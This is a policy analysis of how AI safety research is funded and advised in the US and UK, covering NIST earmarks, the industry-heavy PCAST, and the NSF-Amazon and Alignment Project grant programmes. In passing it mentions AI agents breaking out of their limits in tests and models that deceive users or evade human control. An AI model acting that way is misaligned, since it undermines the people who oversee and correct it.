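NIST is the natural place to look for AI safety earmarks because it runs the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models. The enacted earmarks in the table come from the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act, 2026*. The projects that the House Appropriations Committee proposed in April 2026 for the following year come from its *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies* (2026).

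| Recipient | Project | Amount | List |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Alabama in Huntsville | AI research facility for space and defence | Just over $4 million | 2026 law |
| Grand Valley State University | West Michigan Trustworthy AI Consortium | About $1 million | 2026 law |
| Virginia State University | Centre for generative AI and industrial cybersecurity | About $1 million | 2026 law |
| Florida State University | AI research ecosystem | $4.2 million | House proposal, 2027 |
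| Rutgers University–Newark | AI Assurance & Safety Testbed | $772,700 | House proposal, 2027 |
| University of Texas at Dallas | Institute for Responsible Artificial Intelligence | $772,700 | House proposal, 2027 |
| Cornell University | Cluster of AI chips at Cornell Tech | $772,700 | House proposal, 2027 |

None of the NIST research projects that House members requested in the 2026 law is named as an AI safety project, and the Michigan consortium comes closest. The 2027 proposal has one, the Rutgers testbed, and the Senate still had to agree to it. Most of the other AI projects on the two lists concern job training, medicine, robotics or cybersecurity. A project's title gives little evidence of what a laboratory will do. A safety testbed could examine whether models deceive their users, or it could help local companies check the software they buy.

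The House committee does not seem to have set the amounts by judging what each project needed. More than 100 projects in its 2027 proposal would each get $772,700, including ones for a quantum computing laboratory, a nursing school and an AI safety testbed.

Earmarks are nonetheless large compared with NIST's own work on AI. The 2026 law guarantees at least $55 million for the agency's AI research and measurement. Up to $10 million of that is for expanding the work through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The earmarked research projects in the same account total more than seven times the $55 million.

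### What a developer could gain through a university

Suppose a developer encourages a nearby university to request $1 million for a laboratory that will test AI models. The university's lobbyist handles the request and the local representative adopts it. If the university then spends a quarter of the money on access to the developer's models, the developer makes $250,000 in sales, which is small compared with what a large developer spends on lobbying each quarter. Federal purchasing rules might require the university to consider other suppliers first.

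The other benefits could be worth more. The developer would get outside tests of its products at public expense and could hire graduates who already know its systems. If it supplied free computing, it could influence which experiments the laboratory could run. The results would carry the university's name, and the developer would not be listed as a recipient of the earmark.

Earmarked university projects sometimes have a company's name in the title. The 2026 law gives about $1 million to California State University, Northridge, for the Autodesk Technology Engagement Center; Autodesk makes design software. The House proposal for 2027 includes $363,000 for a "Shimadzu Partnership" at Walsh University in Ohio; Shimadzu makes scientific instruments. Neither entry is evidence that the company lobbied for the money or will receive any of it.

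Local politics makes it hard for a developer to direct large sums through earmarks. A member of Congress wants a project that voters in the district can see, such as a new building or a training course, but the benefits of safety research are spread across everyone who uses AI, most of whom live outside the district. A developer that wanted to direct $20 million a year this way would need about 26 earmarks of the standard $772,700 every year, and would have to persuade a university and a member of Congress for each one.

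The universities that developers might prefer as partners are also poor candidates for earmarks. De Figueiredo and Silverman found that a university received about $50,000 less in earmarks for each top-ranked department it had, perhaps because leading universities prefer to compete for grants. The 2027 House proposal includes no NIST research money for Stanford, Berkeley, MIT or Carnegie Mellon, four of the leading centres of academic AI research. A developer could work with a less prominent university instead, but lobbying would probably achieve little unless that university's legislator sat on an appropriations committee.

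Even complete success would bring in a modest sum by a large developer's standards. NIST's earmarked research projects in 2026 totaled slightly less than the $420 million a year that one hypothetical developer could gain from a looser rule on computer rental.

### The case for earmarks

Earmarks let members of Congress choose which research the public pays for, and members at least have to face the voters. According to *Fiscal Year 2027 Appropriations Guidance*, a form for requesting House projects, the process "ensures that taxpayers get a say". Members often advertise their earmarks. Maryland's senators, for example, announced $151,000 for weather stations and air sensors at Goucher College in a statement on Capitol Releases. Anyone who thinks a project is wasteful can look up who asked for it, but can't look up who claimed the research tax credit, because tax returns are confidential.

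Peer review also has faults. De Figueiredo and Silverman cite critics who say that it concentrates money in a few elite universities, whose scientists fill the review panels, and favours safe projects over original ones. That could be a problem in a field as young as AI safety, where reviewers may have worked for the leading developers or depend on them for access to models. Researchers at a testbed in Newark might ask questions that a panel drawn from the usual laboratories would miss.

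But voters are poorly placed to judge research. They can see whether a laboratory opened, but few will learn whether it found anything useful. A representative answers to only one district, while taxpayers everywhere cover the cost, so local voters have little reason to object to a weak project. Payne's results suggest that this has lowered the quality of the research.

The disclosure rules also have a gap that could hide corporate influence. The published tables list the recipient, project, place, amount and requesting members, but not companies that helped design the project or expect to sell to it. The certificate about financial interests covers only members and their families. Congress could easily fix this by requiring universities to name their corporate partners and main suppliers in each request.

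## The presidential science council and its AI risk report

Congress chooses earmarks one by one, but most federal research money passes through agencies, and outside advisers can influence what those agencies look for. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) is a panel of volunteers from outside the federal government who advise the White House. It awards no grants itself. In October 2026 a White House task force asked the council for a report on the risks of AI. By early December the council did not appear to have met or published the report.

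### Who sits on the council

Donald Trump re-established the council by executive order in January 2025. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Launches PCAST to Restore American Leadership* (2025) said the council would have up to 24 members from industry, academia and government. The order required them to have "diverse perspectives and expertise in science, technology, education, and innovation", according to the American Educational Research Association's *President Trump Announces Appointments to Science and Technology Advisory Council* (2026). Representative Valerie Foushee later complained in a letter that there were no recent public records of the council's progress or membership.

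Trump appointed the first 13 members on 25 March 2026. The posts in the table come mainly from *White House Announces PCAST Members* (Taylor, 2026), an article for the American Institute of Physics (AIP).

| Background | Members |
|---|---|
| Frontier AI developers | Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), Sergey Brin (co-founder of Google) |
| Chips, servers and cloud computing | Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Lisa Su (AMD), Michael Dell (Dell), Larry Ellison and Safra Catz (Oracle) |
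| Nuclear and fusion energy | Jacob DeWitte (Oklo), Bob Mumgaard (Commonwealth Fusion Systems) |
| Investment and other start-ups | Marc Andreessen (Andreessen Horowitz), David Friedberg (investor and farm technology entrepreneur), Fred Ehrsam (co-founder of Coinbase, now in neurotechnology) |
| University research | John Martinis (physicist, University of California, Santa Barbara) |

Huang has since resigned as Nvidia's chief executive, as AI Policy Daily's *Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO* (2026) reported in November. The co-chairs are David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the White House's AI and crypto czar when Trump made the appointments, and Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

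In Trump's first term, eight of the 15 people who served on the council were university scientists. The other seven came from companies. Two were chief executives, and five were heads of research or chief technology officers. Taylor found a similar mix under Presidents Clinton, Bush, Obama and Biden. The share of university scientists has since fallen from more than half to one in 13, and most of the industry members now run or finance companies rather than lead their research.

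FABBS, a federation of behavioural and brain science societies, pointed out in *Trump Appoints Tech Moguls to PCAST* (2026) that only four members hold doctorates, and it doubted that people with "minimal experience in science, research, or policy" could do the job. This criticism is too harsh on some members. Brin, Huang and Su belong to the National Academy of Engineering (National Academies, *NAE Members Appointed to President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology*, 2026), and Martinis has a Nobel Prize. But the members' knowledge is narrow, and none of them works mainly on biosecurity, cybersecurity or AI safety.

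In *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors*, the White House promised more members "in the near future". None appear to have been appointed by early December, which leaves at least nine seats empty, so a few appointments could change the council's balance substantially.

### Developers with and without a seat

Google and Meta each have a founder on the council, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI have no one on it. Goldman (2026), in *Trump taps Zuckerberg, Huang, Ellison for tech advisory council*, called the absence of Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and any Microsoft executive notable.

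OpenAI has business partners on the council. It is a large customer of Oracle, whose executive chairman and former chief executive are both members, but the two companies' interests differ. Oracle, Nvidia, AMD and Dell all sell computing, so they gain when any developer, university or agency buys more of it. They would have reason to favour safety research that trains many large models over research that needs only a few chips. Anthropic's lobbyists have worked on safety standards, but the company would have to make its case to the council from outside.

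### The law on advisory committees

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 governs most panels of outsiders that advise the president or federal agencies. A committee's membership must be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and the work the committee has to do. The appointing official must also try to prevent any special interest from improperly influencing the advice. The committee needs a charter, which lapses after two years unless the government renews it. A federal official must attend each meeting and can end it.

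Whether a committee is fairly balanced depends on its task. A council that advises on how American companies can stay ahead might reasonably consist largely of people who run them. When Trump made the appointments, Sacks described the council's task in similar terms, saying it would help ensure that "America leads—and wins" in AI. The task force then assigned the same people a report on AI's dangers. For that work, the council clearly lacks independent safety researchers, specialists in disease and computer security, and people who expect to be harmed if something goes wrong.

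The balance rule is hard to enforce because the law sets no quotas and some judges have held that courts cannot decide what counts as fair. But in 2020 a federal judge in Washington ruled that a national commission on policing had broken the rule because all its members came from law enforcement. The judge ordered the commission to stop work until it complied. A challenge to the science council would be weaker, because the council has one academic and members from a mix of industries.

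The committee must normally announce its meetings in advance, open them to the public, and make its minutes and working papers available. It can close a session to protect classified information or trade secrets, and discussions of cyberattacks and biological weapons could often be closed on these grounds. A small group of members can draft text in private, as long as the full committee debates it before sending it to the government.

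Ethics rules depend on each member's legal status. A special government employee is an outsider who works for the government for up to 130 days a year and gives independent judgement. They must disclose their finances to ethics officials and, under a criminal statute, stay out of particular matters that would directly affect those finances, unless an official grants a waiver. A representative speaks for an industry or other interest group, so these conflict rules do not apply. In 2004 GAO found that some agencies had appointed as representatives experts whose independent judgement they wanted, which exempted the experts from conflict-of-interest checks.

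Members of earlier presidential science councils have generally served as special government employees. The White House announced the 2026 members without stating their status. Even if the stricter rules apply to them, much of the AI report could fall outside those rules. The criminal statute covers matters such as a contract or a rule for one industry, but not broad policy that affects the whole economy. It probably would not cover general advice on cyber risk, but it might cover advice to make half a dozen frontier developers submit their models for testing. An exemption lets committee members take part in industry-wide matters that affect their employers, but it does not cover shares they own. Brin and Zuckerberg have very large shareholdings, so they might need waivers.

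The council is still more open than the task force it advises. The advisory committee law exempts groups made up entirely of federal officials, which appears to describe the task force. Its members can speak to developers one at a time without announcing a meeting, though companies may still have to list some of those contacts in their lobbying disclosures.

### The request for an AI risk report

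The Super Intelligence Task Force, which takes its name from Trump's preferred term for AI, includes cabinet officials, other Trump appointees and White House staff. It held its first official meeting on 15 October 2026 and agreed to commission the council's report, as Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported. The report is to cover three areas:

- cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure, such as power grids
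- biosecurity and "dual-use" applications, which can serve both useful and harmful purposes
- control of AI models and accountability for them.

The task force adopted its charter on the same day, which started a 120-day period for its work, ending around 12 February 2027. The council's report would need to arrive well before then to have much effect on the task force's conclusions.

The council had planned to meet on Friday 6 November. The meeting announcement said that members would advise the task force. It was expected to be the council's first meeting, according to AIP's science policy newsletter, *THE WEEK OF NOV 2, 2026* (2026). The administration cancelled the meeting. *Trump administration cancels tech panel meeting including Nvidia, Meta CEOs* (Sunil, 2026) reports that the Energy Department, which publishes the council's meeting dates, briefly listed 13 November as the new date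 and then withdrew it.

Technology shares had just fallen, partly because investors feared that Democratic gains in the midterm elections would bring stricter AI rules. The Washington Examiner's *White House cancels tech panel including Zuckerberg and Huang* (2026) linked the cancellation to the election in its headline. The timing is consistent with that link, but the White House has not given a reason, and a scheduling problem could also explain the cancellation.

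By 13 November, the task force had discussed how to get critical industries to report AI-powered cyberattacks, according to *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026). Officials were therefore working on part of the council's first subject without waiting for its report.

### From advice to grants

The task force asked for an assessment of risks, not a list of research to fund. The report could still affect grants if officials used it to decide which risks deserve more study. The table shows how this usually happens.

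| Step | How it normally works | Evidence in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | The council reports to the White House | The task force has requested the report, but the council has not published one |
| Budget priorities | The White House science and budget offices send agencies a list of research priorities | The practice is well established, but no list is known to rely on this council's advice |
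| Calls for proposals | Agencies turn some priorities into grant programmes | No known call comes from the council's advice |
| Awards | Outside scientists review proposals and agency officials choose among them | No known award comes from the council's advice |

Kratsios connects the first two steps because he co-chairs the council and heads the office that helps write the priorities. This gives the council good access, but it does not mean the council has changed anything.

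A small change in priorities can move a lot of money. Suppose an agency has $60 million for AI safety grants and splits it equally between the report's three areas: cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of models. If the agency responds to the report by spending half on cybersecurity and a quarter on each of the others, cybersecurity gains $10 million and the others lose $5 million each. Companies that sell security products might benefit, and a laboratory studying whether models evade human control might miss out on a grant, even if every reviewer acts fairly.

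The Energy Department's Office of Science provides a clearer example of advice about funding. Its *Charges to the Office of Science Advisory Committee* asks that committee to propose near- and mid-term investments in microelectronics by July 2027. It also asks for a strategy on open AI models for science by March 2027, including how the office could build on models from American companies. These requests show a link between advice and spending plans, but not yet any resulting grants. *DOE Science Committee Draws Concerns Over Limited Expertise* (Zhang, 2026) reports that scientists doubt the newly reduced committee is equipped to plan the future of the physical sciences.

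The White House budget office has proposed a rule that would give political appointees direct authority over grant decisions. Congress has blocked it for now through a temporary funding law, and most federal funding under current law runs out on 12 December. AIP reported that the National Science Foundation had begun to change its grant decisions in line with the proposal but has since backed away. If the rule took effect, officials who had heard the council's advice could apply it to individual awards instead of waiting for agencies to write new calls for proposals.

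The White House can also redirect research without the council. In July 2026 it released two documents that could change which scientists and projects receive federal money, according to the Atlantic Council's *How will Trump’s new science strategy change US research?* (2026). In October it announced a $6 billion science plan, as AIP's *THE WEEK OF OCT 12, 2026* (2026) reported. If an AI safety programme appears in 2027, its resemblance to the council's report will not by itself show that the council caused it.

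### Political control of the testing centre

The White House is also taking more control over the government's own source of knowledge about frontier models, the Commerce Department's testing unit. The unit, formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November 2026, two former officials, speaking anonymously to protect current staff, told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its own offices. In the resulting article, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, Burke (2026) says that the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

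*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (Bueno Rebolledo, 2026), an earlier Reuters summary of a story by The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials, whom it did not name, from the centre to the White House. They would answer to Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. A White House official attributed the planned move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. A Commerce official said the commerce secretary had himself invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre six months earlier.

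This is political influence, and neither article contains evidence that a company asked for it. Some critics told the Associated Press that the centre might now soften its findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring it more attention and money. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that companies simply want to weaken the body that examines them.

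But the change concentrates authority. Kratsios co-chairs a council of mostly industry members, heads the office that helps set research priorities and, if the reports are right, supervises the officials who test the industry's models. If the centre found a serious problem and the council's report ignored it, outsiders would have no published test results to challenge the omission with.

### Evidence from medical research and drug approvals

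No study has measured this council's effect on grants. The closest evidence comes from medicine. Deepak Hegde, in *Political Influence behind the Veil of Peer Review* (2009), examined grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, between 1984 and 2003. States with a member on the House subcommittee that handles the agency's budget received between 5.9 and 10.3 percent more research money than states without one, even though scientists review NIH proposals for merit.

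Hegde found that the legislators helped institutions in their states by supporting funding for particular research fields and guiding how NIH distributed it. They did not appear to put direct pressure on reviewers. He estimated that they influenced about $1.7 billion of the $37 billion that NIH awarded in 2002 and 2003, or nearly 5 percent.

The council could similarly affect AI safety grants through the choice of subjects rather than winners. Its power is much weaker because officials can ignore it, whereas the legislators in Hegde's study controlled the agency's budget. A field such as heart disease may also be concentrated in one state's hospitals, but an adviser who wanted to steer AI grants towards a particular company's partners would have to find a subject that suited them better than anyone else.

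Researchers have studied advisers with financial interests more closely in drug approvals. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts to vote on questions such as whether a drug is safe, and it publishes the votes and many of the members' financial ties. Genevieve Pham-Kanter's *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014) analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members from 1997 to 2011.

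| Member's financial ties | Odds of voting for the drug's maker, compared with a member with no ties |
|---|---|
| To the maker only | 1.49 times as high |
| To the maker and its competitors | 1.16 times as high, which could be chance |
| Served on an advisory board for the maker only | 4.97 times as high |

If a member with no ties had a 50 percent chance of voting for the maker, these odds would imply about a 60 percent chance for a member with ties only to the maker, and 83 percent for one on its advisory board. Money may not explain the whole difference, because a company is likely to recruit advisers who already think well of its drug and might vote for it without being paid.

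Individual bias also may not change the committee's answer. Peter Lurie and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at Food and Drug Administration Drug Advisory Committee Meetings*, studied 221 meetings between 2001 and 2004. For the meetings with votes on particular drugs, they recalculated the results without the members who had conflicts of interest. This usually made the margin less favourable to the drug, but it never changed which side had the majority.

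That result is only somewhat reassuring about the science council. In Lurie's sample, 28 percent of members and voting consultants disclosed a conflict, so most votes came from people without one. On the council, 12 of the 13 members come from business, and most of those 12 have a direct stake in AI. Without the members who have a stake, too few would remain to write the report.

Pham-Kanter's finding on competitors may ease concern that the council will favour one AI developer, since Nvidia and AMD sell chips to rival developers and have little reason to prefer one of them. The drug study measured favour towards one company over another, so it could not detect a preference that the whole industry shares, such as for subsidies over binding rules. The council's members are more likely to share that sort of preference than to agree on helping Google or Meta.

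### The case for company expertise

The strongest reason to put companies on the council is that they know things the government does not. A developer can study a model for months before release and has records of how often its AI agents broke out of their limits in tests. It also knows what safety experiments cost and which safeguards slow a product down so much that nobody will use them. A panel of academics might recommend experiments that are impossible without a developer's cooperation, whereas a chief executive can tell staff to provide the data or computing.

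Independent bodies can supply some of this knowledge. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, have recently examined AI's effects on cybersecurity and its benefits and risks in biotechnology (Kearney, 2026, *How the National Academies Are Informing Discussions of AI Progress and Safety*). GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) found that attackers increasingly use AI agents to carry out several stages of an attack with little human help. But GAO took its examples of recent attacks from industry reports, so even its assessment relied partly on what companies chose to publish.

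The government also has fewer independent advisers now. Riddle (2026), in *The U.S. relied on these science advisers*, reported that the government has dismissed hundreds of outside experts since Trump returned to office. Their absence makes company knowledge more valuable and company claims harder to check. The problem is worst for the control of models, where developers know most and the testing centre no longer publishes its results.

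Companies' expertise is a good reason to ask them for evidence, but it does not require giving them nearly every seat on the council. Earlier councils recruited companies' research leaders, who would know more about experiments than most chief executives, and balanced them with university scientists. The FDA goes further and gives industry no vote on its drug advisory committees, though a drug's maker presents its data and answers questions, and an industry representative can join the discussion.

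## Government safety grants co-funded by AI companies

Companies can also put their own money into a government's grant programme. From 2019 to 2021 the National Science Foundation (NSF) and Amazon issued three joint calls for research on fairness in AI. In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund for research on making AI systems do what people intend. Its first backers included Anthropic and Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS). OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026. The grants in both programmes go mainly to universities and non-profit groups, so a developer that backs one benefits by steering the research or using the results rather than by receiving the money.

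### What the companies paid

NSF and Amazon each committed up to $10 million over three years, according to *National Science Foundation and Amazon Team up to Pursue Fairness*, from the engineering society ASME. For the first call, NSF (2019) budgeted $7.6 million and expected to make six to nine awards of up to $1.25 million each. For the last, NSF (2021) kept the same budget but cut the maximum award to $1 million. Amazon Science's *U.S. National Science Foundation, in collaboration with Amazon* reported that 13 projects won funding in that round.

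Amazon's contribution to each project is harder to find. Researchers submitted a single budget, and the two funders told the winners afterwards how they would divide the cost. NSF's public list of awards shows only NSF's share, according to the agency's *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon*.

The Alignment Project began with more than £15 million. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* says AWS also offered up to £5 million in computing credits, but it is unclear whether the £15 million includes them. *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* says the total had passed £27 million by February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The government gave no figure for Anthropic or Microsoft.

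OpenAI contributed about 21 percent of the £27 million. Together, OpenAI and AWS supplied about 39 percent if that total includes all of the AWS credits, or about a third of £32 million if the credits were additional. Whatever Anthropic and Microsoft gave would raise the companies' share, so outsiders can't tell whether companies paid for more than half of this government-run programme.

The UK AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications and funded 60 projects, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. At an average of £450,000 per project, OpenAI's money would cover about 12 of them. The institute planned a second round for the summer of 2026, but later told applicants in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme was unlikely that year.

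### Who decided what

The two programmes gave their company backers different powers.

| | NSF and Amazon | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|
| Call for proposals | Issued in both names | Written by the institute, with guidance from outside advisers |
| Review | NSF and outside experts, without Amazon | Institute staff, then a separate panel; funders could add their own scores |
| Choice of winners | NSF officials | A selection board |
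| Rights to inventions | Free licence for NSF and Amazon | Free licence for the Alignment Project |
| Publication | Prompt publication and open-source code | Any limits decided case by case |

Amazon could not take part in or observe NSF's review of proposals. An NSF programme officer normally sent each proposal to three to ten outside experts, then made a recommendation to a more senior official. Amazon learned only how many proposals NSF received, how many organisations applied, and how many proposals fell into each rating category. The 2021 rules also barred people from applying as Amazon employees or consultants, although a professor who did some work for Amazon could still apply in a university role.

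Amazon gained more influence after the selection. It paid its share under its own contract or gift agreement with each university, and it could require progress reports, calls and site visits. NSF told researchers not to give Amazon confidential information, and it did not share the reports it received with the company. Amazon's researchers could advise a project only if the award-winning team consented.

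In return for its funding, Amazon received a worldwide licence to use any invention from the research without paying, and to let others use it. The public got much of the benefit too, because researchers had to release their code under an open-source licence. But the call ruled out licences such as the GNU General Public License, which requires anyone who distributes a modified program to share the source code. Amazon and its competitors could therefore build the code into closed products without sharing their changes. Researchers who wanted an exception needed both NSF and Amazon to agree.

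In the Alignment Project, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute reviewed short proposals and picked 101 for the next stage. They helped those applicants improve their plans, and a panel that excluded the researchers who had helped assessed the full proposals. However, *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allows each funder to "review and score applications according to their own criteria". The institute does not appear to have disclosed which funders did so, or how much their scores counted. Anthropic and AWS were already backers when applicants received this guidance.

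OpenAI has a good case that it did not affect the first round. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* states that the company's money does not influence selection and only lets the fund support more projects that experts have already vetted. OpenAI joined publicly on the day the institute announced the winners, so it probably had little chance to shape the call. A company that had already given £5.6 million would be in a stronger position to shape any later round.

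The terms on results are also looser than NSF's. Researchers own their inventions, but the Alignment Project gets a free licence that it can pass on to others, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). It is unclear whether every company backer can use that licence. Start-ups may receive venture capital in exchange for shares, and the investors may want to keep commercial information private. According to the UK government's official grant listing, *The Alignment Project*, commercial applicants should expect additional terms from the funders.

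### Benkler's criticism and NSF's reply

In May 2019 Yochai Benkler, a law professor at Harvard, criticised the Amazon programme in *Nature*. He accepted that companies have an essential role but argued that they should lose "the power they have gained to frame research" into the social effects of their products (Berkman Klein Center, *Don't let industry write the rules for AI*, 2019). He also pointed to Facebook's funding of an AI ethics centre in Munich, which The Intercept (2019) put at $7.5 million. Benkler wanted governments to pay for independent research and make companies share data with the researchers through protected databases.

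In an email to the trade publication AIwire, NSF repeated that Amazon "will not play a role in the selection of proposals for award" and said that the results would be open to everyone (*NSF Gets Pushback on AI Ethics Research*, 2019). It also defended partnerships with industry, saying they bring "pressing, real-world" challenges to university researchers.

The promise about selection properly answered the charge that Amazon would favour its friends when choosing grant recipients. But Benkler's main complaint was about who chooses the research questions, and in defending partnerships, NSF partly concedes that companies help choose them.

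Suppose 100 research teams want to study software that ranks job applicants. Sixty want to make the rankings fairer, and 40 want to find out whether employers should use such software at all. If the call for proposals covers only work on fairer rankings, an honest panel will choose the best ten of the 60. The other 40 are excluded even if the company that sells the software never sees a grant application.

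The Amazon call sought AI systems that people would find trustworthy and that would be "readily accepted and deployed", and predicted that the funded projects "will enable broadened acceptance of AI systems". Each project had to include some new computing and a plan for using the results in real systems, and NSF returned proposals without such a plan unreviewed. NSF also expected a computer scientist to lead each team. A sociologist who wanted to study whether a city should stop using an algorithm would have had trouble qualifying. NSF's *Supporting the Foundation of Fairness in AI* later explained that framing questions around real-world data and systems would let technology companies apply the results quickly.

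But the call was broader than Benkler's criticism might suggest. Its open-ended list of topics included accountability, ways to detect bias in systems already in use, and proofs that some definitions of fairness contradict each other. In 2021 NSF and Amazon added social bias and the involvement of affected people in design. NSF also cited a 2017 forum and a 2018 workshop on fairness, so scientists were asking many of these questions before Amazon funded research on them, and NSF might have written a similar call by itself. Benkler identified an opportunity for influence, but there is no public evidence that Amazon removed a topic or changed a result.

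Amazon's leverage also depends on what NSF would otherwise have done with its $10 million. If NSF would have spent it on fairness anyway, Amazon doubled the funding for that research. If NSF took it from other subjects to match Amazon's offer, each dollar from the company redirected a dollar of public money. Amazon's own grant scheme, which the NSF call advertised, already covered fairness, so the partnership mainly added NSF's money, reviewers and reputation.

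The Alignment Project is less open to this criticism because a government body, the UK AI Security Institute, wrote its research agenda. *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* (Hilton, 2025) explained that the institute had deliberately concentrated on areas it thought AI safety researchers underrated. Companies still had some indirect influence. The institute's *Our priority research areas* suggested that applicants look for ideas in lists by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the non-profit Redwood Research. It acknowledged covering some topics in more detail because the institute or its collaborators had already worked on them.

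The UK AI Security Institute says seven outside advisers also "guide the direction and research focus" of the project. Most are academics, but Sydney Levine works at Google DeepMind, and Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University joined OpenAI's board in 2024. The US law that requires balanced advisory committees does not cover a British panel.

### Cash, computing credits and model access

The £5 million in AWS credits is not directly comparable with OpenAI's £5.6 million grant. Researchers can spend the credits only on AWS services, at AWS's prices, whereas they could spend cash on salaries or on computing from any supplier. If another supplier would do the same work for £70,000, then £100,000 in credits is worth £70,000 to the project. Those credits may also cost AWS much less than £100,000 to provide, particularly if the machines would otherwise stand idle.

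Cloud credits can tie a project to its supplier even after they run out. A team may store its data with AWS, write its software for AWS tools and train its students to use them. When the credits end, the team has to start paying AWS or spend time and money moving elsewhere. This gives the supplier a good commercial reason to offer credits.

Credits can also affect which research gets funded. They cannot pay a mathematician's salary, so a fund with plenty of credits and little cash can more easily support large experiments than theoretical work. The AI Now Institute argues more broadly that companies influence AI research because they control the expensive resources it needs. Any such effect was probably small in the Alignment Project's first round, since the project funded work in mathematics, economics and learning theory.

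Access to a model ties researchers to a company more closely than access to computing does. A team can move most experiments from one cloud company to another, but a team that studies whether a particular chatbot deceives its users needs that chatbot. Developers usually provide access through an API, which lets researchers send questions to a model running on the developer's computers. The developer can change or withdraw the model in the middle of a study, and its terms of use may forbid some tests. Outside researchers usually can't inspect the model's internal workings through an API. They also have reason to soften their criticism of a company whose permission they will need for their next paper.

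According to LatestLY, Anthropic said it was contributing "compute resources", which could mean rented machines, access to its models or both. The project's website has since offered API credits as well as cloud computing, without naming the supplier. City AM's *UK backs global AI safety plan with AWS and Anthropic* said that heavy reliance on corporate partners raised questions about independence.

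Both programmes included some protection. NSF promised that no researcher would have to use Amazon's software or computers. NSF's 2019 call allowed Amazon to provide these directly, but by 2021 Amazon could only refer researchers to publicly available products. The British institute arranged computing from other suppliers as well as AWS, and let applicants request dedicated hardware for security or safety reasons. A government could go further by asking companies for cash and buying the computing itself. That would not solve the problem of model access, because only the developer can supply its own model. AI companies have also supported a government prize with credits.

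### Which projects would a developer welcome?

The topics of the funded research roughly indicate whether the companies' involvement kept out research that was awkward for them. The sources for the Amazon projects in the table are Amazon Science and Nextgov's *How NSF and Amazon Are Collectively Tackling Artificial Intelligence-Based Bias* (2021). Two of the Alignment Project's grants are taken from the institute's announcement and two from Stanford's management science and engineering department. The assessments are judgements about how a developer might react.

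| Research | Why a developer might welcome it | How it might embarrass one |
|---|---|---|
| Making speech recognition more accessible (Amazon programme) | More people could use voice products | It could show whom current products fail |
| Bias in hiring (Amazon programme) | Customers may trust hiring software more | It could show that current software discriminates |
| A more predictable way to train models (Alignment Project) | It might also make training faster and models better | Little risk |
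| The data that AI agents need to reflect people's honest preferences (Alignment Project) | Products could serve users better | It could show that current training data misleads models |
| How training could produce a catastrophically dangerous system (Alignment Project) | Developers could avoid the danger | It could suggest that current methods are unsafe |
| "Scientist AI", a design meant to be safe from the start (Alignment Project) | Developers could copy its safeguards | It could suggest that they are taking avoidable risks |

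Most of these projects could produce bad news for a developer, so the companies' money did not limit the programmes to flattering research. The clearest example is the Scientist AI grant to LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. LawZero trains part of its system to have as little agency as possible, while frontier developers are selling increasingly independent AI agents.

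However, none of the six investigates a particular company's conduct. A study of whether OpenAI or Anthropic ran the safety tests it had promised, or how often either reported serious incidents late, would embarrass the company far more than a general theory of dangerous training. It would fit the Alignment Project poorly, because the fund looks for ways to prevent harm from misaligned systems. One innocent explanation is that a fund for technical research does not have to do a regulator's job, and the institute tests models itself. The table also covers only a few of the projects, and the funders chose some of them as examples for publicity.

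OpenAI's account of what outsiders should study is convenient for OpenAI. The company says frontier laboratories are best placed to do work that depends on advanced models and a lot of computing, while independent researchers can explore theories and unusual ideas. That division of labour is sensible as long as outsiders lack access, but developers decide how much access to give. Developers would then hold most of the direct evidence about their models. OpenAI also wants outsiders to prepare for the possibility that today's main methods will fail, which is hardly self-serving.

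### Donors who do not build AI

Government funders have preferences too. In December 2023, leaders of the House science committee wrote to the director of NIST about its planned grants for AI safety research. Three Democrats and three Republicans signed the letter, according to the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee's *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence* (2023). Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023) reported that the lawmakers wanted details of how NIST's new AI Safety Institute would award and oversee the money.

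The letter followed reports that NIST planned to work with RAND, a large non-profit think tank. *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* described RAND as having ties to technology billionaires, the AI industry and effective altruism. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and it has directed a lot of money towards preventing AI catastrophes. DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND’s influence on AI safety body* (2023) reported that RAND had also helped shape President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which gave NIST much of its safety work.

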